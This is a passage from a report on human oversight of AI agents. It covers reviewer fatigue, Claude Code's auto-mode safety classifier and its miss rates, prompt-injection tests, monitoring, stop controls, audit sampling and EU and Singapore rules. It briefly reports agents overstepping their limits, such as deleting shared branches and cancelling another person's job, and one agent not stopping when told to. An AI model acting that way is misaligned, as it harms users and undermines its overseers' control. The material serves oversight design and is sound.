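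Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and possible consequences. They warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference. For example, an agent that stopped asking about a kind of command after 20 approvals could be basing a permanent rule on approvals someone gave because they were tired.

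### A simulation of reviewer fatigue

Sending more actions to a human reviewer could make an agent less safe if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents and classed 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. An AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

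The reviewer's reliability, or chance of catching a dangerous action, follows this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. Each request beyond C lowers reliability by two percentage points (a slope of 0.02), down to a floor, r_min, of 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

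| Capacity (requests) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, safety is highest when the agent escalates only some of its actions to the reviewer. Many dangerous actions run unseen if it escalates few of them. Escalating every action tires the reviewer with harmless requests, which leads them to approve dangerous ones later. A company with such a reviewer should escalate roughly the riskiest two-thirds of actions and let the rest run.

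Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people. The peak depends on that assumption, because if the reviewer's reliability never fell, escalating more actions could never make the agent less safe. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers during a break.

Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve but suggests that the simulated catch rates are too high. At its lowest, the simulated reviewer still catches 20 per cent of dangerous actions, more than the testers caught even early in a session. The simulation also unrealistically makes two-thirds of actions dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary work are harmless. Selective escalation could be more valuable in ordinary work, but the table's percentages would not apply there.

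Turan also shows how much safety labels depend on the definition of "dangerous". An AI model labelled the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. As the pragmatic reviewer it called 87 of them safe, and as the cautious one only 45. A company whose human managers disagreed this much would have to settle which actions reviewers should refuse before it could calculate a catch rate.

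### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. It suggests tracking response times and the override rate, which is the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. It also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm.

A low override rate is ambiguous, like a high approval rate, but a sudden change is more informative. If a clerk's override rate falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent while colleagues with the same kind of invoices stay at 4 per cent, the clerk has probably changed, not the agent. The company should assign invoices at random so that this comparison is fair.

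Looking for outliers identifies careless reviewers only if most reviewers are careful. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command, so the outliers were those who refused it. A company that investigated every outlier could end up investigating its best reviewers.

A very short response time can show that a reviewer didn't read the material, since nobody can read a 40-page contract in four seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a full log of the agent's steps in time order took longest, at 39 seconds, but refused fewer bad requests than those who saw the same facts better organised and took 33 seconds. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must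 have been spent making the fix rather than reading more closely.

A company should at least measure review time from when the reviewer opens the request. Otherwise, a payment that waited three hours and was reviewed for three seconds looks like a careful decision. Even then, a reviewer who knows they are being timed can leave a request open without reading it.

Yu and colleagues propose a second look at work from reviewers who have approved many changes in a row. This makes sense on GitHub, where only about a third of reviews were approvals and ten in a row would be unusual. It would be almost useless for Claude Code's permission requests, where long runs of approvals are normal. At a 97 per cent approval rate, even if refusals came at random, users would approve on average about 32 requests between refusals, and more than a fifth of 50-request sequences would contain no refusal.

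They also suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much of an agent's work. Rotation may help against habits that build up over months, and a newcomer may notice something that others have stopped seeing. A jump in refusals whenever a different person takes over can also reveal a problem. But the decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so breaks and shorter shifts may matter more. Rotation also has a drawback, because a clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years is more likely than a new clerk to notice an odd invoice.

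IMDA advises training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. Some evidence suggests that practice with feedback works. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants recognised more of the errors in the second round, although they did not check more often. They had also had more practice and may have suspected a trap, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

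The effect of a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 50 per cent of silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. That second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. Training addresses a lack of knowledge, but many of Anthropic's testers probably knew enough to refuse and did not read closely enough to do so. They were professionals, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

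Planting errors, as Hsu and colleagues recommend for banks, measures the catch rate directly. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind. With one planted command per person, it measured the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points but revealed almost nothing about any individual. A company that plants two wrong payments a month for each of its ten clerks could tell whether the team catches 80 per cent of the errors or only 40 per cent, but it would need many months of tests to compare two clerks.

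Planting errors also makes reviewers read more carefully, because they expect a test. This helps as long as the tests continue, but a catch rate from one announced week of testing would overstate the rate for the rest of the year. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A clerk who catches every altered account number may still miss a second invoice for the same delivery, so the company should plant both kinds of error and add new kinds whenever a real error gets through.

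## Agents that run without human approval

Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one dangerous command in seven. A company may therefore lose little protection when it stops asking people for approval, as long as it adds a better safeguard. At Singapore's highest level, "agent operates, human observes", the safeguard can be an automated check before each action, live monitoring with a way to stop the agent, or an audit afterwards. Only the automated check can prevent the first bad action. Monitoring limits how many follow, and an audit finds some of them days or weeks later, when it may be too late to repair the damage.

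### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Automated checks can use fixed rules instead of AI. For example, software can compare every receiving account with a list of verified suppliers. IMDA prefers fixed rules, especially for higher-risk actions, but sees a use for AI-based checks where a risk is hard to put into a fixed rule. Shell commands are one example, because the same command can tidy up one folder and destroy the only copy of someone's work in another.

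Claude Code's auto mode uses AI to check such actions. It began as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became the default on most subscription plans on 14 August. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Users can switch back to manual approval.

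Anthropic describes a sequence like this:

1. Fixed rules let safe actions pass. These include reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, where developers can usually restore an earlier version.
2. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow the action. It reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
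3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons step by step.
4. If the second look confirms the block, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code brings the user back in. If it is running where no user can answer, it ends the run.

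The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a code project. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Auto mode should block both actions. Both were attempts to carry out the user's request, so a check for malicious behaviour alone would have missed them.

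The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and keeps instructions that an attacker has planted in a document from reaching it. It also means the classifier sometimes lacks context. For instance, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate scan examines what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

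### What the tests found

Anthropic first tested the check on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because a check that blocked one harmless action in 12 would constantly interrupt the agent's work. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed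 to.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, most refusals may be false alarms. Suppose that ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The check would block eight of them and about 40 harmless actions, so about five out of six refusals would be wrong. A human reviewer with that record would soon stop paying attention, but fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, and after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

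Later tests used different actions, so their miss rates do not form a trend. The check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, which reduced its miss rate on these attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to known examples.

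In July 2026, Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The effect of a check was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time when it had full access and 5.8 per cent when OpenAI's automated reviewer checked its actions.

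The comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 is the evidence closest to ordinary work. Serious unintended harm appeared in 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manually approved ones. An AI model scored severity from 0, for a reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, and the figures count harm scored 7 or more. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every level of severity.

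The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its safety systems flagged in each mode. If they had flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than typical manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode is more than twice as safe.

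Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. When it first explained the design of auto mode, it wrote that the mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. For most users, it is fair to compare auto mode with the careless approval they actually give, but a company with a careful reviewer and a critical database should keep the reviewer.

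### Writing the rules without seeing the cases

People write the rules that auto mode applies, but nobody sees most of the cases. Under the four conditions for meaningful control, nobody controls an individual action, because nobody has the information or time to change it before it runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is less strict, since it allows human control at a distance.

A simple payment rule can fit that description. A finance manager who blocks transfers to any account not on the supplier list can work out beforehand what the software will do with every possible payment. The manager has in effect decided all the cases at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

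Auto mode's rules are less predictable, and no single person writes them all. Anthropic supplies fixed instructions and more than 20 default rules on what to block, such as destroying data or switching off logs. Anthropic says each organisation can then list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. The user's request determines what counts as authorised. Because the classifier must interpret all of this together, an organisation can know roughly how often it errs but not what it will decide in a given case. The error rate can also change without any decision by the organisation, because the model behind the classifier can change. The first tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

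The company sets the policy but does not review individual decisions. It can make its control effective by reading reports of refusals, checking a sample of decisions, and correcting the policy when it produces bad results. If it does none of this, it has delegated the decision to Anthropic and its classifier, regardless of what is in the settings file.

A company can also combine the check with human approval. In auto mode, Claude Code still follows explicit rules that require it to ask a person, so a developer could approve every database deletion and leave other commands to the classifier. That arrangement is "agent operates, human approves". Auto mode alone is closer to "human observes", although the user returns after repeated refusals. The user may then find it hard to help because they haven't seen the work that led to the refusals. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without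 asking clarifying questions, which removes another chance for a person to notice a misunderstanding.

### Alerts during the work

Live monitoring needs alerts, because nobody can read everything a busy agent does. IMDA describes several kinds. A threshold alert goes off when, for example, the invoice agent tries to open the payroll database or makes 50 payments in a minute. An anomaly alert uses statistics to find unusual patterns, such as a first payment to a new country at 3 a.m. A company can also have another AI agent read the log and report inconsistencies.

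Thresholds are easy to explain and test, but they miss problems that look normal from outside. For example, an agent may silently assume that two suppliers with similar names are the same company and then make 30 payments of ordinary size. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test for monitors that look for such problems. A monitor must find important choices that the agent did not show its user, including assumptions and departures from instructions, and cite the evidence so that a person can verify them. Requiring evidence is sensible because an alert that only labels a run "suspicious" leaves the person to search the whole log.

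IMDA advises companies to decide in advance how to respond to each alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review. A serious alert may justify pausing the agent until a person has looked into it, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting the agent down and switching to a backup process.

Whether the software pauses an agent first or asks a person first matters a great deal when the agent is fast. Suppose the invoice agent pays 200 invoices in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and an alert goes off a minute after the first wrong payment. If the clerk opens the alert four minutes later and takes five minutes to understand it, the agent has made about 33 payments since the error, worth roughly $80,000 at the average size in the earlier example. If the software pauses the agent as soon as the alert goes off, the agent has made about three. It makes no more payments while the clerk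 investigates, but every false alarm also holds up the work.

### The time a person needs to understand a run

Reviewing the record of an agent run may take longer than five minutes. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a standard dashboard, participants took an average of 145 seconds per question and got 80 per cent right. With the researchers' own interface, which visually separates different kinds of action, they took 90 seconds and got 93 per cent right.

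At those speeds, the 14 or 15 questions about each run would take about 35 minutes with the standard dashboard and 22 with the better one. The study was small, and one participant's score of 50 per cent pulled down the standard dashboard's accuracy. The conditions were also easier than in an emergency, because the runs had ended and participants had been told where to find the information. A clerk who responds to an alert has to work out which questions to ask while the agent may still be acting.

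Longer runs take longer to understand. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for research. Their typical runs lasted from a few minutes to over 19 hours, and they reported spending 30 minutes to three hours making sense of a run afterwards. One participant needed 30 minutes to an hour for runs that lasted half an hour or less. These are the participants' own estimates, and understanding a scientific result takes more than deciding whether to stop an agent. But they suggest that someone who starts monitoring halfway through a complicated run cannot catch up in a minute or two.

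One person watching several agents has even less time for each. Reid and colleagues say systems of many agents can fail when oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene." If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, 12 alerts take up a person's whole hour, and any more wait in a queue, as approval requests would. A company therefore gains very little by removing approvals if it then sends hundreds of alerts to the same clerk.

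Software can do some of the monitoring and correction. Zhao and colleagues tested an automated manager that compares an agent's work with its task and returns the work if something is missing. With one of the small models, the agent completed 44 per cent of its work before the check and 78 per cent after it. However, the scoring program only checked that the required files existed. An automated manager may detect that a report is missing but not that a completed report contains a wrong figure.

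### Stop controls

The observer's only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues leave open how to design it and what monitoring the observer would need to know when to use it. People hesitate when their only option is drastic. If stopping a nine-hour run in its eighth hour means losing all the work, an observer with a vague suspicion will probably let it finish.

Pausing an agent is less disruptive than stopping it, because the observer can look more closely and then let the agent continue. Being able to go back to the step where a problem began is also useful. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) notes that people who see an agent drifting from its goal typically have to abort the run and start again. The paper's system, VibeTrace, lets them follow how later steps depend on earlier ones and intervene where the problem arose. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, someone who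 can redirect the agent like this is no longer just an observer. A company that wants to limit damage therefore has a reason to give people more control than the definition of an observer requires.

The stop control has to work outside the model, since Summer Yue's typed messages did not stop OpenClaw. A reliable control halts the software that carries out the agent's actions and revokes the agent's access to other systems. For the invoice agent, it should also stop any helper agents and cancel transfers already waiting in the bank's queue. Otherwise the bank may keep sending money after the screen shows that the agent has stopped.

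Buyers often cannot learn much about an agent's safeguards from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including how users can monitor them and stop them in an emergency. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries related to safety. The researchers did not test the agents, so an undocumented safeguard may still exist and a documented one may not work. A company should therefore try the stop control during a realistic task and count how many actions the agent completes after someone presses it.

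### How much an audit finds

If neither a check nor a monitor stops a bad action, an audit may still find it. Most companies can audit only a sample, and the chance of finding a problem follows a simple formula:

chance of finding at least one bad action = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose an agent takes k bad actions and an auditor checks a random share s of all its actions. The sample misses each bad action with probability 1 − s, so it misses all of them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. If the auditor checks 5 per cent of actions, a single bad action has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. With ten bad actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

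For example, Dayos audits a sample of its lowest-risk IT tickets biweekly. IMDA's case study does not give the sample size, and "biweekly" could mean twice a week or every two weeks. Suppose the audit happens every two weeks and Dayos receives 500 tickets in that time, 300 of them in the lowest tier.

| Share checked | Tickets to read | Chance of finding a single bad ticket | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
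|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 30 | 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 60 | 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 150 | 50% | 99.9% |

The audit is much more likely to find a repeated fault than a single one. If the agent misunderstands a rule and wrongly grants access ten times, a 20 per cent sample will probably reveal it. If it gives one intruder access to one folder, the reviewer would have to read half the tickets for an even chance of noticing. If a fault recurs once in every audit period and the reviewer reads a 5 per cent sample, there is about an even chance that nobody has found it after 13 audits, which is half a year.

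The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad ticket in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 40 per cent of them, a 5 per cent sample works like a 2 per cent sample, and the chance of finding at least one of ten bad tickets falls from 40 to 18 per cent. Auditors have more time than someone who must approve an action before work can continue, but they can get tired and careless too.

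Dayos could improve its odds of catching a harmful mistake, without reading more tickets, by checking the riskier ones more often. Suppose that 30 of the 300 tickets are access requests and the rest are password resets and status inquiries. If the reviewer spends 12 of the 15 checks on access requests, each wrongly granted request has a 40 per cent chance of being checked, up from 5 per cent. The other three checks should remain random, because the agent may have mislabelled a dangerous ticket as routine.

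A single clean audit proves little because the sample is small. After 15 tickets without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. After a year of clean audits, or 390 tickets, the upper limit falls to about 0.8 per cent.

Finding one bad ticket in a sample of 15 should prompt a wider search. At that rate, 20 of the 300 tickets would be bad, but the sample is so small that the real number could be anywhere from one to about 95. The company should check all tickets of the same kind, reverse the errors it can, and correct the rule or instruction that caused them. It needs complete logs to do this, and it should compare them with the records of the affected systems, because the agent's recorded reasoning may not reflect how it actually made its decisions.

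An audit can also find an error too late to repair it. In a two-week cycle, a bad ticket that is in the sample waits a week on average for its audit. That delay may be acceptable for a wrong software licence, but not for a bank transfer that the company can recall for only 30 minutes, so auditing cannot be the main control for payments.

### Reviewing a long run afterwards

A ticket takes minutes to audit, but an overnight run may contain hundreds of connected decisions. Suh and colleagues give the example of a research agent that reads 120 papers, runs 46 experiments and writes 166 reports. Early on, it narrows the study from six families of AI models to two and adopts a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. Both choices affect every report, yet a random sample of the reports could look faultless. An auditor should therefore start with the decisions that shaped the rest of the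 work.

Their system, Atlas, displays a run as a tree of the directions that the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and links each result to the decisions behind it. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs and reported that Atlas helped them understand the agent's decisions better, and with less effort, than an ordinary chat window and file list. These reports are encouraging, but they don't establish that Atlas helps reviewers find more errors.

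*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that better displays may not be enough, and that meaningful oversight of office work requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. In its study, 16 people used an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. They detected errors that, according to the paper, a later review would not have revealed. The argument is persuasive for a spreadsheet that somebody will rely on and defend. It is too demanding as a general rule, because a company with thousands of password resets gains more from an occasional audit than from a person in every conversation.

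### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

Some researchers argue that no combination of these controls justifies removing people. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) assess agents at different levels of autonomy against values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They find that autonomy can bring benefits, for example by letting an accurate agent complete more kinds of tasks, but that risks to people rise as users give up more control. Safety suffers most, because harmless actions can combine to cause harm and the agent can create processes that its guardrails do not cover. They see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

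Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the error. The example is a strong argument for human involvement in decisions that could kill millions. But those people had independent information and the skill to use it, and somebody approving an agent's two-hundredth request of the day may have neither. The example therefore supports checking against an independent source at least as strongly as it supports involving a human.

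Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of an agent that a person only observes may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and for tasks where human input makes the results worse, perhaps because the information is too complex for the user to understand. HAS-Bench offers some support for the second exception, since input from a simulated human turned some of GPT-4.1's successes into failures, although it helped more often than it hurt.

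Both exceptions need conditions. An environment is no longer closed once somebody uses its output, so a company can let an agent write and test code unattended in an isolated system, but it needs to check the code before it reaches customers. If a task is too complex for people to contribute to, they may also be unable to judge the result. This second exception is safest where software can verify the outcome. For example, if an agent plans delivery routes, a program can calculate their total length and confirm that every customer is on one.

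The two sides also define full autonomy differently. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can create and run new code beyond what its developers have provided for, while Feng and colleagues use the term for an agent that the user can only watch or switch off. An agent that sorts files all night with fixed tools is fully autonomous by the second definition but not by the first. Claude Code in auto mode writes and runs new code, but within rules that people have set, so whether it meets either definition is debatable.

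The claim of "no clear benefit" now looks weaker for agents that fall just short of full autonomy. Anthropic reports that developers at its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. These developers may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better code, but the figure suggests that fewer interruptions have some benefit. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this, because they oppose only full autonomy and want to preserve useful semi-autonomous agents.

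How much control people must keep is still in dispute. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable override systems and people who can say "no" when an agent goes wrong. An off-switch gives an observer that ability in principle. It may be enough for an agent that works slowly on reversible tasks, where the observer has an hour to understand a problem. But if an agent makes an irreversible payment every 18 seconds, the observer can stop only the payments it has not yet made.

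## Legal duties and accountability

Neither the European Union nor Singapore prescribes a single level of human involvement for AI agents. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on a limited class of "high-risk" systems. It sets out what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, but with one exception it doesn't specify when they must approve something. Singapore's framework describes the levels, but using them is voluntary.

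### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they run. The provider can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

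The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

Suppose an agent ranks 500 job applicants and emails the unsuccessful ones. The recruiter needs to know that the agent tends to misread unusual careers, and must be able to reinstate an applicant it ranked too low. If the recruiter stops the agent after 200 emails, a safe state presumably includes a record of who was emailed.

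These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives companies some room to argue about how much is required. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what meaningful control requires, but neither mentions time to review. A regulator could count time as part of "support", since a recruiter who has to check 500 rankings in a morning cannot monitor them closely.

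The wording on automation bias is weak because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. In the developer survey described earlier, those who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites the duty of effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. An inspector can check whether a stop button works, but would have to do something like plant errors to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

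Companies may also offer poor evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who has authority over whom, but not whether the reviewer has the training or support to use that authority.

Besanson proposes turning the duties in Article 14 into checks that software performs while an agent runs, so that the system produces its own audit trail. The trail could prove that the software held a purchase order until a manager approved it, but not that the manager read the order. Besanson says the design does not certify legal compliance.

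The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the waiver removes the second check in some of the cases with the most at stake.

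Two inattentive reviewers can still approve most bad requests. If each refused only 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and their mistakes were independent, at least one reviewer would refuse in about 25 per cent of cases. Checking faces is a different task, so the figure could be much higher. It could also be lower if each reviewer relies on the other.

### Which agents it covers, and from when

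Most office agents will fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, even if it makes large payments, because the high-risk categories are mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and rights rather than a company's money. A recruitment agent like X0PA's would be high-risk if a company used it in the EU.

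Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed that date.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

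Companies should not count on another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates instead of making them depend on when technical standards are ready.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could matter a great deal for agents, which change often. If a company launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and replaces its model six months later, someone must decide whether that change is significant. Adding a tool that lets the agent reject applicants directly seems more clearly significant, because it changes what the agent can do to people.

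The same regulation lists agentic AI among "emerging" technologies in its codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but Article 14 does not mention agents. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The guidelines may settle some of the open questions.

### Which of the four levels could satisfy the article

Until then, a company has to rely on the text. The table gives one reading of it for a recruitment agent, using Singapore's levels.

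| Level | Actions it could suit | What the company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Any | A stop control, and enough time to read each request |
| Agent and human collaborate | Changing the selection criteria, drawing up a shortlist | Someone who follows the work closely enough to step in |
| Agent operates, human approves | Ranking applicants, with approval before any rejection | A stop control, and a way to correct rankings that nobody approved |
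| Agent operates, human observes | Booking interviews, sending reminders | Live monitoring, a stop control, and a way to correct bookings |

The "collaborate" level fits most naturally because, under IMDA's definition, a person can pause the agent or take over. But a lower level does not guarantee compliance, since a recruiter who can veto every action may still not understand what the agent is doing.

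At the top level, a later audit alone would not be enough, since the article requires oversight while the system is in use. A company that added monitoring and a stop control could reasonably argue for letting the agent book interviews unattended, because wrong bookings are easy to change and an observer who notices a pattern of them can stop the agent.

Rejections are harder to justify at that level. A recruiter can reinstate a rejected applicant while the job is open, but not after somebody else has taken it. The article lets the overseer "disregard, override or reverse" an output, but when an output can't be reversed, disregarding or overriding it helps only before it takes effect. That suggests that a person should either approve each rejection in advance or have enough time to step in before it takes effect. A provider could reply that approving each rejection is disproportionate when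 there are thousands of applicants, and the text doesn't clearly rule out that argument.

The two-person rule leaves the least choice about human involvement. An agent may search for matches unattended, but it must stop before anyone acts on a match, so the "human observes" level is not allowed for that step.

Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers are able to do. A company could give its recruiters every tool it lists and find that they approve everything by reflex. The article leaves open whether those recruiters are "effectively" overseeing the AI system, which is probably its most important unanswered question.

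### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore has no AI-specific legislation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) says Singapore relies on existing laws and voluntary frameworks, with more emphasis on practical controls in 2026.

Members of parliament have repeatedly asked whether this will change. In July the MP Alex Yeo asked whether the government would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) did not commit to this and said the need for regulation depends on how organisations use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. Employers that use AI, for example, will still have to follow the fair-hiring rules in the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act.

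In August another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked what standard of care applies to companies whose agents act without human review of individual decisions. MDDI (2026) restated that these companies should have clear governance structures, meaningful human accountability, and controls that match the system's risks and autonomy. This gives little guidance on whether a company would be negligent if it let its agent make payments below $5,000 without approval.

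Courts may have to decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm despite reasonable precautions. In answer to an earlier question from Cai about such harm, MDDI (2026) said that courts can apply existing principles of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). MDDI is also studying whether there are gaps in accountability. Under ordinary contract law, if the invoice agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the company will usually still owe the supplier. If the agent harms someone with whom the company has no contract, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care.

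In a lawsuit, a claimant might cite the advice on irreversible actions in IMDA's voluntary framework as evidence of what a careful company does, and the company might cite it in its defence. A customer can also write parts of the framework into a contract with a supplier, which makes them binding between the two. The framework's four levels are still not law, but a company that ignores them without a reason takes some legal risk.

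### Guidance for banks and for security

Financial firms face more specific expectations under MAS's AI risk guidelines. They should meet the first set from 7 October 2027 and the second by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

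The first phase covers governance, an inventory of AI uses and the ability to assess their risks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the inventory should name the people accountable for each use, and that human control over AI systems comes in the second phase. A bank could therefore have named an accountable person for every agent a year before MAS expects it to have the full set of controls. Basic policies are enough for uses that could do little harm, such as proofreading emails.

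These are guidelines rather than legislation, but a bank is unlikely to ignore its supervisor's written expectations. The guidelines may well have more practical force than IMDA's framework, which no regulator enforces.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also released draft guidance on agents for public consultation in October 2025, as an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems, according to HSF Kramer. IMDA still cited the draft in the version of its framework updated on 5 June 2026. The addendum does not create a legal duty to have a person approve anything.

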